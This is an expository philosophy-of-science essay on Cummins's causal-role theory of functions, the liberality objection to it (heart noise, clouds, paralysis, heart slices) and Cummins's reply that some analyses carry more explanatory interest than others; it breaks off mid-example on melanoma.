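# The liberality objection to Cummins's account of functions, and the restrictions proposed to meet it

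## What Cummins said a function is

Biologists, engineers and psychologists routinely explain things by citing functions. For example, the function of the kidneys is to remove waste from the blood, and the function of a fuse is to break a circuit when the current gets too high. Philosophers of science call such statements function ascriptions, and have argued since the 1950s over what they mean and what, if anything, they explain. The American philosopher Robert Cummins gave one of the most influential answers in *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975). He held that a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the larger system containing it, when someone explains that capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. Critics object that this account is far too generous, since almost any effect of almost anything contributes to some capacity of something. This is known as the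 liberality objection, or the promiscuity objection, and several philosophers have tried to meet it by adding restrictions to Cummins's account.

### Functions and other effects

Most things have many effects that are not their functions. Larry Wright, whose 1973 paper "Functions" shaped much of the later debate, gave the example of the telephone on his desk, whose function is to let people communicate quickly and easily. It also takes up room, disturbs him at night and reflects light, but these are not its functions. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to thump or put wiggly lines on an electrocardiogram. Even a useful effect may not be a function if it is accidental. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, mentions a laptop that slips out of a bag and happens to hold a door open, though nobody would say that this is what the laptop is for. A philosophical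 account of functions should say where the line between function and accident falls, and why.

Wright distinguished functions from other effects by asking why the thing is there. On his view, X has the function F when X is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of X's being there. If "because" refers to natural selection, this is close to the modern selected-effect account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) gives one of the standard versions. Garson, a current defender of the theory, illustrates it with zebra stripes. Biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones. Deterring flies is therefore the function of the stripes, and citing it helps explain why zebras have them. Because function depends on history, a trait can have a function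 it cannot perform. A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, which is why biologists can call it defective.

A causal-role function, also called a Cummins function, is a part's contribution to a capacity of the system containing it. This contribution does not depend on the part's history, so two hearts that do the same things now, in circulatory systems that work in the same way, have the same causal-role functions whatever their ancestry. It does not depend on purposes or goals either. Amundson and Lauder, who did much to establish "selected effect" and "causal role" as the names of the two accounts, point out in *Function Without Purpose* (1994) that this is unusual. Other philosophers who leave history out still tie functions to an organism's present needs or goals, or to its survival and reproduction.

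### Explaining why a thing is there

Cummins reached this position by attacking what he saw as an unexamined consensus. Its classic statements were an essay by Carl Hempel from 1959 and Ernest Nagel's book *The Structure of Science*, from 1961. Both men started, as McLaughlin, in *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science*, notes, from the practice of physiologists and cultural anthropologists, who study a part of an organism or a society by asking how it helps to keep the whole going. Cummins found two assumptions at work in both:

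- (A) Scientists ascribe a function to something in order to explain why that thing is present.
- (B) A thing performs its function by having certain effects on a containing system, namely effects that contribute to some activity of that system or help to keep it in some condition.

Together the two assumptions imply that the heart is present in the body because of what it does for the body. Cummins complained that nobody had systematically defended either one, and he set out to show that (A) is false.

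Hempel and Nagel both thought that to explain a fact, such as the presence of a heart, is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. Hempel considered this argument: this animal is working properly; it can work properly only if its blood circulates; if it had a heart, its blood would circulate; therefore it has a heart. The conclusion does not follow, because something other than a heart might be circulating the blood. Changing the third premise to "its blood would circulate *only* if it had a heart" makes the argument valid, but that premise is false, since surgeons have kept blood moving with artificial pumps. Nagel accepted the stronger kind of premise anyway, replying that, as far as anyone knows, green plants cannot photosynthesise without chlorophyll. Cummins answered that this may be true of chlorophyll, but the corresponding premise about hearts is still false.

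A defender of Nagel might restrict the claim to normal circumstances and say that in a vertebrate that no surgeon has touched, at the present stage of evolution, a heart *is* necessary for circulation. Cummins replied with the example of kidneys. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, yet in normal circumstances it is not necessary for that, because the right one would manage alone. One could answer that only the pair has the function, and that neither kidney has it until the other fails. But Cummins asks us to suppose that scientists had at first known only about the left kidney. Everything they said about its function would then have been false because of an organ they had not yet discovered. The brain is a messier example, because its two hemispheres duplicate some of each other's mechanisms. Scientists can often say what such a mechanism does without being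 able to say when the organism would be lost without it. So a part's function need not be a necessary condition of anything. This seems right, and it means that anyone who identifies a part's function with what the system would lose by its removal, not only Nagel, has to address redundant parts.

The trouble disappears if one reverses the argument. If a vertebrate has a beating heart, connected in the usual way, one can deduce that its blood circulates. If it has a working kidney, one can deduce that waste leaves its blood, whether or not there is a second kidney. On this reading, the function helps explain something about the containing system, and the explanation takes the part's presence as given.

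Cummins also had a deeper objection to (A). Even if someone could deduce the presence of chlorophyll from the occurrence of photosynthesis, this would no more explain the chlorophyll than the length of a building's shadow explains the building's height. To explain why a natural structure is there, one has to cite what caused it to be there, and pumping can't be what caused the heart to be there, because a heart pumps only once it exists. An artefact's function can explain its presence, but only by supplying the maker's reason for putting it there. For example, a sundial has an upright pointer because its maker wanted something to cast a shadow that shows the time. If the pointer were instead a piece of masonry that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people had told the time by it for centuries, it would have the same function, but this explanation of its presence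 would be false. No one put hearts into vertebrates for a reason, so Cummins thought that this kind of explanation does not apply to them.

Cummins rejected the obvious reply that natural selection takes the place of the maker. An organism has a structure because its inherited genetic plan specifies that structure. Mutations alter the plan without regard to what the resulting structure will do, and selection can eliminate bad plans but cannot change one. His evidence was the contractile vacuole, a small sac that freshwater protozoans use to expel excess water. Marine protozoans also have it, though their problem is losing water. The vacuole is almost certainly present in both for the same reason, but its function differs, so Cummins reasoned that its function cannot explain its presence.

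This is the weakest part of Cummins's paper. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, grants that what a particular heart does played no part in producing that heart. But what earlier hearts did is part of the reason why plans specifying hearts still exist. Mutation determines which plans are tried, and selection determines which of them last, through the effects of the structures they specify. Cummins comes close to conceding this when he writes that selection "can trim the set" of plans. Yet in *Neo-teleology* (2002) he still denied that a trait's function explains its presence, and added that to suppose otherwise trivialises natural selection. Few followed him, and Amundson and Lauder, who defend his concept of function, describe a consensus among philosophers of biology in favour of selected effects.

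Cummins's account needs only the weaker claim that scientists also use functions to explain what a system can do, and McClamrock fully agrees with that claim. Selection may well explain why there are hearts, but explaining how a circulatory system moves oxygen is a separate task.

### Why not fix the goal in advance?

That leaves (B). A theory built on (B) needs a rule for deciding which of a thing's many effects count. Cummins called every such theory a "selected-effects" theory, meaning that the *theorist* selects certain effects by means of a formula. Natural selection need not be involved, and Hempel and Nagel are both selected-effects theorists in his sense. His term is easily confused with the modern selected-effect account, Neander's and Garson's, which is named after Darwinian selection.

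A rule is needed to pick out which effects count as functions, because every effect contributes to some condition of the containing system. The appendix, Cummins observed, keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. Hempel's rule was that the effect must help to keep the system in "proper working order". But Cummins argued that to be in proper working order just is to be able to perform one's functions properly, so the rule explains the function of a part by appeal to a function of the whole. For example, expelling water is the contractile vacuole's function because it contributes to a function of the protozoan. The analysis fails if the protozoan has no function. If it has one, then by the same rule that function must contribute to a function of something larger, and so on until there is no larger containing system.

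One could instead specify the favoured condition without the word "function", most naturally as life and health. This gives the right result for hearts and chlorophyll, but contributing to life and health is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a function. In certain salmon, the proper functioning of the sex organs kills the fish. Adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but nobody thinks this is a function of adrenalin secretion.

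Survival of the species is a better candidate. It gets the salmon right, and it gives the contractile vacuole the function of expelling excess water only when the organism is in fresh water. Cummins's counterexample is the pigeon. Suppose pigeons had no serious predators, plenty of food within reach and no need to migrate, so that flying merely wasted energy and no longer helped the species survive. People would still say that a function of a pigeon's wings is to enable it to fly. Anatomists would still want to know how the skeleton makes flight possible. They would stop analysing the skeleton that way only if the wings stopped working as wings, as has happened in penguins and ostriches.

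Cummins thought that these failures had a common source, which would undermine any theory that picks out a condition in advance and counts only contributions to it as functions. The theorist may say that maintaining the favoured condition is itself a function of the whole system. That either leaves a function ascription the theory has not analysed or starts the regress. Or the theorist may say only that biologists reserve the word for these effects. That might be accurate, but it does not explain why they call these effects *functions*, as a philosophical account was supposed to do.

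McClamrock replies to this argument that what matters is *past* contribution to survival, which handles all the cases. The salmon's reproductive organs helped its lineage to last. Obesity was probably not a major killer while human metabolism was evolving. Pigeons' ancestors benefited from flight, so flight remains a function of the wings even if it has become useless. Because pigeons have that history, the example cannot show, as Cummins thought it did, that biologists can analyse functions independently of evolutionary considerations. Defenders of a historical theory can also answer his closing question. They can say that these effects deserve to be called functions because they explain why the trait is there. This answer relies on (A), so Cummins's case against a historical restriction is only as strong as his case against (A), which is not very strong.

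Cummins's position looks stronger when the restriction names a present condition, such as health. Defenders of that restriction still need a reason for privileging the condition, and they cannot use the historical one.

### Two ways of explaining a capacity

Cummins explains why some effects are functions by saying that people speak of functions when giving a certain style of explanation. He begins with dispositions. If the function of something in a system is to pump, it must be able to pump in that system. To have a disposition is to be subject to a regularity. For example, salt is soluble, which means that it would dissolve if put in water. Not everything dissolves in water, so the regularity needs to be explained. Cummins describes two strategies for explaining it.

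The subsumption strategy brings the regularity under a general law that applies to much more than the things with the disposition. Cummins borrows an example from Brian O'Shaughnessy, who used the word "elevancy" for the tendency of an object to rise in water of its own accord. Elevant objects are less dense than water. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water displaced. For an elevant object, this force is greater than the object's own weight, so the object rises when released. The explanation uses one feature of the object and some general physics, without attributing a function to any of the object's parts.

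The analytical strategy breaks a disposition *d* down into other dispositions *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, which belong to the object or to its components. The explanation has to show that exercising these in a "programmed" way results in an exercise of *d*. Cummins calls the exercise "programmed" if it is organised in a way that one could write out as a program or a flow chart. People who explain things this way usually talk of capacities rather than dispositions, and he follows them. The capacity being explained is the analysed capacity, and the simpler ones cited to explain it are the analysing capacities.

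An assembly line, for example, has the capacity to turn out a finished product. To explain how, one divides production into tasks, assigns each task to a point on the line, and notes that the workers and machines at each point can do theirs. Doing the tasks in the right order yields the product. A worker can also whistle or complain about the management, but his function on the line is whatever he does that helps explain the line's capacity. If the line makes two products, one of his skills may be his function with respect to one and irrelevant to the other.

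Circuit diagrams work in the same way, since each symbol stands for anything that has a certain electrical capacity and the lines show how the components connect. Cummins claims that much of biology and psychology works this way too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* uses colour vision as its example. People can tell colours apart partly because three kinds of cone cell in the retina respond differently to different wavelengths of light, and further cells combine these responses into a signal for the brain. The capacities of the molecules in a cone cell's pigments can then explain how the cell responds. The analysis can continue until it reaches capacities simple enough for the subsumption strategy, which explains them by general laws. According to the encyclopedia, Cummins came to treat the analysis as only the first stage of a complete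 explanation. The second stage is to show which physical structures have the capacities that the analysis cites.

### The definition

Cummins's definition, the ninth numbered statement in his paper, ties functions to explanations of this second kind. Let *S* be a containing system, *x* something in it, and *A* an analytical account of how *S* is able to ψ. Then, relative to *A*, *x* has the function of φ-ing in *S* if and only if:

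1. *x* is capable of φ-ing in *S*; and
2. *A* accounts "appropriately and adequately" for the capacity of *S* to ψ, in part by citing the capacity of *x* to φ in *S*.

Conley fills in the symbols for the standard case:

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the case of the heart |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | the containing system | the circulatory system |
| ψ | what *S* can do (the analysed capacity) | transport oxygen, waste, hormones and other materials around the body |
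| *x* | the part | the heart |
| φ | what *x* can do (an analysing capacity) | pump blood |
| *A* | the analytical account | the standard physiological account of how circulatory systems work |

The physiological account explains the transport of materials partly by the heart's capacity to pump blood. So relative to this account, the heart's function is to pump blood.

On this definition, a thing has a function only relative to an analysis. According to Cummins, "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification only because everyone takes the usual physiological account for granted. The definition also avoids the regress that troubled Hempel's rule, because the ψ-ing of the circulatory system has to be something the system can do but need not be a *function* of the system. A protozoan can therefore have parts with functions while having none itself. An organism has a function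 only when someone analyses a capacity of a larger system it belongs to, such as a hive or an ecosystem.

A heart that cannot pump fails clause 1, so it appears to lack the function of pumping, although we want to say that it has the function and is failing to perform it. Most philosophers on both sides have concluded that causal-role functions leave no room for malfunction. Conley disagrees, because a failing heart may still be capable of pumping efficiently *given medication or surgery*, and the circulatory system's capacity to move materials efficiently then depends on the same help. The heart would meet clause 1 under those conditions and count as defective for falling short under others. This helps with hearts that doctors can treat, but it is harder to see how it helps with a heart beyond repair.

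The liberality objection arises from clause 2. The definition does not require ψ to be useful, healthy, intended or favoured by selection, because Cummins had argued against any such requirement. Only the words "appropriately and adequately" can therefore keep the heart's thumping from counting as a function. Cummins treated these words as a matter of degree, depending on how much an analysis explains, which he called its explanatory interest.

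## What the liberality objection claims

People who make the liberality objection usually start from an example, such as the thumping of the heart, which seems to be a function by Cummins's definition. The argument behind the examples runs as follows:

1. Cummins's definition puts no limit on the analysed capacity. Any capacity of any containing system will do.
2. Whatever effect of a part one chooses, the containing system has some capacity to which that effect contributes.
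3. So any effect of any part can be one of its functions.
4. Biologists distinguish a part's functions from its other effects.
5. So Cummins's definition does not capture what biologists mean by a function.

Nobody disputes premise 1, since Cummins deliberately left the choice of capacity open. Even his defenders Amundson and Lauder agree that this leaves him with a problem. Someone who already knows a system's goal can restrict functions to the effects that contribute to it. Cummins gave up goals, so he needs another way to limit what counts as a function.

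Defenders of selected-effect functions can more easily explain why making noise is not a function of the heart. As Wright said, the heart is not there because it makes sounds. Cummins replied in a note that it is not there because it pumps blood either, and that Wright should explain any special sense of "because" in which it is. This reply depends on his doubtful claim that natural selection does not explain why hearts are present.

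### An argument Cummins had used against others

Cummins himself made the observation in premise 2 when he criticized Hempel and Nagel, using the appendix as an example. His other example was the beating of the heart, which keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet. He complained that Nagel's general formula ignored this problem and was therefore open to "trivialization".

Nagel accepted some of this. McLaughlin (2009), in *The Dispositional View*, quotes him as recognising that all of an item's effects would have to count as functions if each helped to maintain some goal. But Nagel did require a goal. Cummins dropped that requirement, so his account looks more exposed to the argument than Nagel's. To show how much Cummins functions depend on what one is trying to explain, Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, quotes the sentence that Cummins had aimed at his opponents.

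Requiring a goal would not completely rule out the heart's noise as a function. Cummins mentions the philosophers Frankfurt and Poole, who pointed out in 1966 that heart sounds contribute to health and survival because doctors use them in diagnosis.

Cummins thought that he could escape his own argument because he picked out functions by a style of explanation, not by the condition they help to maintain. This helps only if some effects do not fit that style. Every effect contributes to *some* capacity. A body with a thumping heart, for example, has the capacity to have something thump inside it, and the heart's thumping contributes to that. But clause 2 of the definition requires an appropriate and adequate account, and explaining a thump in the body by a thump in the heart hardly accounts for anything. A critic therefore needs a stronger version of premise 2, on which every effect has a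 place in an appropriate and adequate analysis of some capacity.

### The circulatory noise

Cummins tested his definition on an analysis that he considered obviously trivial (statement 10 in his paper). Each part of a mammal's circulatory system continuously makes its own sound, and together these sounds form a "circulatory noise" that the system can produce at various volumes and tempos. The heartbeat makes the noise throb, and the heart's capacity to beat at various rates explains the system's capacity to vary the tempo.

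In terms of the definition, *S* is still the circulatory system and *x* is still the heart, but ψ is now making a noise of variable tempo and φ is making a throbbing sound of variable tempo. Cummins presumed that everything in this analysis is true. If the analysis is also appropriate and adequate, then relative to it the heart has the function of making a throbbing sound.

Cummins wanted to avoid this result, but he allowed in a note that making a noise may be a function of the heart relative to *some* analysis. He thought that the mere availability of the circulatory-noise analysis should not support saying so. In another note, he mentions the suggestion that heart sounds have a psychological function. Suppose the regular thump helped to explain how a baby can fall asleep on someone's chest. Cummins thought that, in the context of an analysis like that, it would not even sound odd to say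 that the heart functions as a noise-maker.

For Cummins, the analytical strategy has to be appropriate for the explanation, so wanting to understand the heart's noise is not enough to make producing it the heart's function. Summaries of his view can make it sound more permissive. According to Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, Cummins's account implies that the heart's function would be to make thumping noises if investigators wanted to understand how the circulation produces sound. Weber adds that many critics object to this implication in particular.

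Cummins accepted that this puts a burden on him. For his account to draw any distinctions, he wrote, it must be a nontrivial matter whether an analysis is available and appropriate. He also considered the possibility that people use the word "function" arbitrarily, so that there are only arbitrary distinctions to draw. He said he could not take this seriously, but gave no argument against it.

### Four ways of having too many functions

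An account of functions can be too liberal by allowing too many capacities, too many containing systems, too many contributors to a single capacity, or too many ways of dividing one system into parts. Critics have not always distinguished these problems, but a restriction that solves one may not solve the others.

The heart's noise is a case of too many capacities, since the circulatory system is an ordinary system and only the choice of capacity is strange. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, gives a more troubling example of the same problem. Myasthenia gravis is an autoimmune disease that causes paralysis by disrupting the muscles' receptors for acetylcholine, the chemical by which nerves make muscles contract. Garson argues that if researchers took an interest in the disease, a causal-role account would entitle them to say that causing paralysis is a function of the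 receptors.

It does little to help Cummins to reply that a disrupted receptor contributes to paralysis only by failing to do something, and that a failure is not a capacity. Cummins treats capacities as dispositions, and the receptors have a disposition to bind the antibodies that disrupt them, which an analysis of the body's susceptibility to paralysis could cite. Diseases are also hard to dismiss as trivial, because explaining how a disease develops can be as complicated as explaining how a healthy body works. Garson makes this point about anencephaly, a birth defect in which much of the brain is missing. Requiring the system to be complex will not explain why the neural tube, the structure in the embryo that develops into the brain and spinal cord, does not have the function of producing anencephaly.

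The best-known example of too many systems comes from Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. The containing system is the water cycle, and someone wants to explain how it keeps the soil moist enough for plants to grow. Clouds contribute by making the rain that fills streams and rivers, so by Cummins's definition, making rain is arguably their function. According to Amundson and Lauder, Neander gives a similar example from geology, in which the movements of the earth's plates have a function in a tectonic system. The definition does not require the containing system to be alive or made by people.

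Unlike with the circulatory noise, people have good reasons for wanting to know how soil stays moist, and the explanation involves several processes that depend on one another. So if it is wrong to say that clouds have a function, it is not because the capacity is silly to ask about. Amundson and Lauder reply that one should judge Cummins's account by what scientists actually do, and that scientists do not carry out functional analyses of such systems.

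Millikan thought it "quite true" that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, and she did not offer them as a refutation of Cummins. She argued that they have no function in another sense of the word, because they have no purpose. She distinguished "functions as", which she thought Cummins had explained well, from "the function of", which she took to be about purposes. A rock may function as a paperweight without that being the rock's function. In *Biofunctions* she complains that other writers still set her against Cummins, although she considers his sense of the word equally legitimate.

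Elliott Sober's example, which Amundson and Lauder also report, shows how there can be too many contributors. The heart has mass, so it contributes to the organism's weight. Here the containing system is an organism, and its weight is a sensible thing to ask about, but the liver, the bones and the contents of the stomach all contribute to it in the same way. If contributing is enough, every part of an animal has the function of helping it to weigh what it does.

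For Cummins, what belongs to a system also depends on the analysis, so one cannot limit the contributors by first listing the system's parts. He held that something is part of the nervous system because its capacities figure in an analysis of what that system does, such as responding to stimuli and coordinating movement. His example was the glial cells, which surround and support the neurons. They are certainly part of the brain, but he thought there was some question whether they are part of the nervous system or merely auxiliary to it.

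The remaining problem is that the account allows too many ways of dividing a system into parts. We usually explain how a heart pumps by describing what its chambers and valves do. But someone could also divide the heart into ten horizontal slices and describe how each slice moves during a beat. Together, correct descriptions of all ten would account for the pumping, so each slice would seem to have a function. The containing system and its capacity are the standard ones, and only the division into parts is odd.

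Millikan raises a broader version of this problem in *Biofunctions*, using a washing machine. The machine cleans clothes, rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room, so one has to specify which of these to analyse. But even if one chooses cleaning clothes, there is no single system to analyse. The machine needs a fairly level floor, normal gravity and a suitable electricity supply. Suppose it fills with water and stops, and the floor then happens to shake in a way that washes the clothes. An analysis could count this as one of the ways the machine works or as a lucky accident. People could also disagree about whether a repairer's visit is an input to the system, or whether a certain change counts as damage. Millikan concludes that one lump of matter can be many different Cummins systems at once, even with the same output.

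She does not think this makes the concept useless, but she thinks biologists who want to use it need a principled way to say where a system begins and ends and under what conditions it operates. One cannot appeal to what the washing machine's designer intended, because Cummins functions are supposed to be independent of design.

These problems are different, so a single restriction is unlikely to solve them all. If only organisms and artefacts could be containing systems, clouds would no longer have functions, but the heart would still have the function of making noise. Restricting the capacities to those that help an organism survive would exclude paralysis, but would still allow an analysis that divides the heart into slices.

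### Is it a fault that functions are relative?

Suppose every effect were a function relative to some appropriate analysis. Whether this would refute Cummins depends on what premise 4 means. Biologists do distinguish functions from other effects. Garson points out that a dolphin's fin can act as a hook that tangles the dolphin in a net, but people do not usually describe the fin as a mechanism for doing this. He quotes the biologist G. C. Williams, who wrote in 1966 that one should clearly not regard a fox's paws as a mechanism for making paths through snow. Ecologists draw the same distinction for whole species. Morrow (2022), in *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions*, defends a causal-role theory with an added condition, partly to explain why ecologists call some of the things species do in an ecosystem functions and not others.

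Cummins can also distinguish functions from accidental effects, as long as one holds the analysis fixed. Relative to the usual account of how the circulatory system transports materials, pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not. Millikan observes that on Cummins's account an effect is "accidental" only in the sense that it does not help to explain the capacity someone has chosen to analyse. But even Garson accepts that once researchers have settled what the whole system does, there are substantive constraints on what functions its parts can have.

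Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger on a moving train can be at rest relative to the carriage while travelling at 100 miles an hour relative to the ground. Both are facts, and nobody thinks physics is too liberal because an object has different speeds relative to different things. The claim that functions are relative to a chosen capacity is also weaker than John Searle's claim that they depend on people's values.

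On Cummins's account, one cannot say without qualification that pumping is *the* function of the heart. Cummins can explain why people say it anyway, since the physiological account is familiar and nobody uses the heart's noise to analyse anything. But if that were the whole explanation, people should ascribe different functions when they analyse something else, and in medicine they often don't. Someone can study how myasthenia gravis causes paralysis and still say that the function of the receptors it attacks is to make muscles contract, and that the disease prevents them from doing so.

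So relativity by itself does not seem to be a fault. The stronger complaint is that biologists use the word "function" for contributions to some capacities but not others, even when they are trying to explain both kinds of capacity. Again, only the words "appropriately and adequately" in Cummins's account could explain this difference.

Cummins could avoid most of the examples by accepting Millikan's distinction and claiming only to have defined "functions as". Few people would object to saying that clouds function as rain producers. But his definition explicitly covers "the function of" as well, and he thought it captured the central explanatory use of functional language in science. If he gave up "the function of", he would have to admit that biologists also use "function" in a way he has not explained.

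### A separate complaint about malfunction

Critics often pair the liberality objection with another, that Cummins's account leaves no room for malfunction. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan moves almost immediately from the clouds to a defective can opener that will not open a can even when forced. Opening cans is still its function, which is why people call it a can opener. She says the same of a diseased heart. Neander likewise argues that biology requires a normative notion of function, one that specifies what a part is *supposed* to do.

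The clouds illustrate both complaints, which may be why people treat them as one. Millikan says that the rain cycle cannot malfunction. A cloud that produces no rain has not failed at anything, whereas a heart that stops pumping has. But the liberality objection is that Cummins's conditions are not sufficient, because a thing can satisfy them and still not have the function, while the complaint about malfunction is that they are not necessary, because a thing can have a function without satisfying them.

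Cummins was aware of the second problem and set it aside. He allowed that one can properly say a device has the function of preventing accidents even if it cannot prevent them, if one means that its designer intended it to. He thought such intentions play no part in scientists' functional analyses of brains, organisms and societies.

An answer to one complaint does not necessarily help with the other. If only contributions to survival counted as functions, the heart would no longer have the function of thumping, but a heart that could not pump would still have no function of pumping. Conley's treatment of failing hearts allows for malfunction but does not answer the liberality objection. As Conley acknowledges, it seems to imply that a cloud that fails to rain on a farmer's field might be dysfunctional. Conley therefore defends Cummins's definition only as a *necessary* condition for having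 a function, and leaves open what must be added to make it sufficient.

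## Cummins's own reply: some analyses explain more than others

Cummins thought the analysis of the circulatory noise was true but explained almost nothing. He graded analyses by their explanatory interest, and held that the less of it an analysis has, the less sense it makes to talk of functions. Amundson and Lauder describe this as replacing an external test, such as Nagel's appeal to goals, with internal tests. Cummins looked only at how the capacities within an analysis relate to one another.

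### The three measures

According to Cummins, an analysis has more explanatory interest:

- the less sophisticated the analysing capacities are than the analysed capacity;
- the more the analysing capacities differ from it in type; and
- the more complex the organisation of parts and processes that the analysis attributes to the system.

Cummins's favourite illustration comes from automata theory, the mathematical study of abstract computing machines. Each component of a computer may do little more than store a one or a zero, yet the computer can solve logic problems and recognise patterns. Storing a digit is far simpler than solving a logic problem, and a different sort of activity. Cummins thought the analytical strategy appealed to psychologists because they hoped it would show how a brain made of fairly simple components could do sophisticated things.

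The computer also shows why he thought complex organisation follows from the other two measures. A component that stores a digit cannot solve a problem by itself, and neither can a million of them unless they are connected properly and work in the right order. The wider the gap between what the parts can do and what the whole can do, the more the organisation has to contribute. If there is no gap, some part can already do what needed explaining, and the organisation contributes nothing.

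This argument works better for sophistication than for type. A gas presses steadily on the walls of its container because its molecules keep bouncing off them. A steady push is a different type of thing from a collision, but the molecules need no special organisation to produce it. Complicated organisation doesn't guarantee a difference in type either. A contraption of fifty levers that passes a ball from one shelf to another would have a complicated organisation, but each lever would move a ball, much as the whole contraption does. An analysis can therefore rate highly on one measure and poorly on another. Cummins claimed only that explanatory interest is "roughly proportional" to the measures, and did not say how to weigh them in such cases.

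### Pumping and thumping compared

Cummins said of the circulatory noise that its analysed and analysing capacities differ little, if at all, in type and sophistication. He did not score the usual account of circulation, but one can do it for him:

| Measure | Pumping as an explanation of circulation | Heart noise as an explanation of circulatory noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in sophistication | Wide: supplying every tissue with oxygen and removing its waste is a more sophisticated task than squeezing blood out of a chamber | Almost none: the heart throbs at various tempos, and so does the whole noise |
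| Difference in type | Fair: squeezing is mechanical, while supplying tissues also involves an exchange of chemicals | None: both are capacities to make a sound |
| Complexity of organisation | High: valves keep the blood moving one way, vessels branch to reach the tissues, and materials pass through the walls of the smallest vessels | Low: the parts make their sounds at the same time, and the sounds add up |

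Pumping scores much higher, as it should. The measures also give low scores to some of the other examples. Explaining the body's weight partly by the heart's mass scores zero on every measure, because the body's weight is just the sum of the weights of its parts. Dividing the heart into ten horizontal slices also scores poorly. Each slice contains bits of muscle, valve and chamber wall, so describing how it moves during a beat is hardly simpler than describing the beat.

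The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies Cummins's reply to an example from Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt's capacity to obstruct the liquid is neither simpler than the pipe's capacity to control the flow nor really different from it, so the analysis has no interest. But if the pipe belongs to a heating system that works only because the dirt is there, an analysis of how the system heats a house would involve plenty of organisation, and it would have to mention the dirt as well as the boiler and the pump. Cummins's measures apply to whole analyses, so a part that got there by accident can benefit from a high score due mostly to the other parts.

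### The bell and the synthesizer

Cummins also used the measures to explain when two different things can have the same explanation. A person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way, even though one is made of nerve cells and the other of circuits, because most of the explanation lies in the program and both could be following the same one. A bell and a synthesizer can also make similar sounds, but nobody would expect the explanations to be similar. The synthesizer has components that do different jobs, and how they work together explains the sound. The bell rings because of the shape and stiffness of its metal. It has no organisation of simpler capacities, so one uses the subsumption strategy, explaining the ringing by general laws about vibrating bodies.

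Cummins put the circulatory noise at the same end of the scale as the bell. He thought one could explain it by the subsumption strategy "without significant loss", and that talk of functions is therefore strained.

I doubt that the noise belongs there, and the reason is that Cummins described it so thinly.

 

A physiologist can say much more about heart sounds. The two thumps come mainly from the heart's valves closing, one pair after the other, while pacemaker cells and nerves control the rate. None of these parts does anything like producing a throbbing noise of variable tempo by itself, and they have to act in the right order. Even Cummins's version cites the heart's capacity to *beat* at various rates, which is a capacity for movement rather than sound. A fuller analysis of the noise would cite many of the same parts as the analysis of pumping and would probably score nearly as well.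 Relative to this analysis of the noise, a function of the valves would be to close with a thump.

### What counts as sophisticated?

Cummins defined neither "sophisticated" nor "different in type", and the encyclopedia reports that people have found his restriction vague. How far two capacities differ in type depends a good deal on how they are described. The heart's capacity and the circulatory system's are of the same type if we say that the heart moves blood and the system moves blood around the body, but of different types if we say that the heart contracts and the system supplies oxygen. Defining a sophisticated capacity as one that takes a complex program to explain would make the measure of sophistication repeat the measure of organisation.

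Cummins's 1977 paper "Programs in the Explanation of Behavior", which the encyclopedia quotes, describes the analytical strategy as breaking a disposition down into "relatively less problematic" ones. In 1975 he had described it as breaking a disposition down into *other* dispositions, and used differences in sophistication only to grade the result. The new wording makes part of that grading standard a condition for using the strategy at all. If the heart's throbbing is just as puzzling as the circulatory noise, explaining one by the other does not count as even a poor functional analysis. This answers the liberality objection more firmly, but what people find problematic depends on what they already understand, so a part might lose a function merely because physiologists had learned more about the capacity they were analysing.

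His 1983 book, *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*, is less help here. It adds a requirement to show which physical structures have the analysing capacities. This rules out analyses that cite imaginary parts, but it doesn't rule out an analysis that cites the heart's thumping, because hearts really do thump.

### False, or only pointless?

It is unclear whether a low score makes a function ascription false. Clause 2 of the definition requires an appropriate analysis, so if the analysis of the circulatory noise is not appropriate, it is false that the heart has the function of making noise relative to that analysis. But Cummins calls talk of functions in such cases "comparatively strained and pointless", and a pointless statement can still be true. His conclusion is also about the *appropriateness* of function ascriptions, which he calls a matter of degree.

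If low-scoring ascriptions are true but pointless, the critics are right that Cummins's account makes thumping a function of the heart. He can explain why biologists never mention this function, but not why they deny that it is one. If low-scoring ascriptions are false, there should be a score below which they become false, and Cummins did not offer one. He admitted that there is no black-and-white distinction, which he thought might be "philosophically disappointing".

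Amundson and Lauder accept this messy outcome. One could make it tidier by requiring biologists to specify a system's goals before they analyse it, but Amundson and Lauder argue from the work of anatomists that this would hinder scientific practice too much. A concept can be useful without having a sharp boundary. No exact height separates tall people from everyone else, yet a man of five feet is plainly not tall. Cummins could similarly say that pumping is clearly a function of the heart, thumping clearly is not, and some cases in between have no definite answer.

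Selected-effect functions may not be all-or-nothing either. Natural selection acts more strongly on some traits than on others, and its strength changes over time. A defender of the selected-effect account has to say how much past selection is enough to give a trait a function. They could answer that any amount is enough, but this might commit them to a great many functions that biologists do not recognise.

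So Cummins's account is not much at fault for making function a matter of degree. It matters more that the things that score highest are often not the ones biologists most confidently call functions. Protecting the brain is clearly a function of the skull. But the head can withstand a blow largely because the skull can. These two capacities differ little in sophistication or type, and the analysis involves hardly any organisation, so it scores about as badly as the analysis of the circulatory noise. Cummins could include the skull in a larger analysis of how an animal stays alive, which would score better, but nobody needs that analysis to be confident about what the skull is for.

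### A tumour with a high score

The measures can also give a high score to something harmful, such as the spread of a cancer. Goldwasser (2023), in *Standard aberration*, describes a mechanism that Peinado and colleagues investigated in 2012 in melanoma, a skin cancer:

1. Melanomas, mostly at a late stage, release tiny membrane-bound packages called vesicles, which carry a protein called Met.
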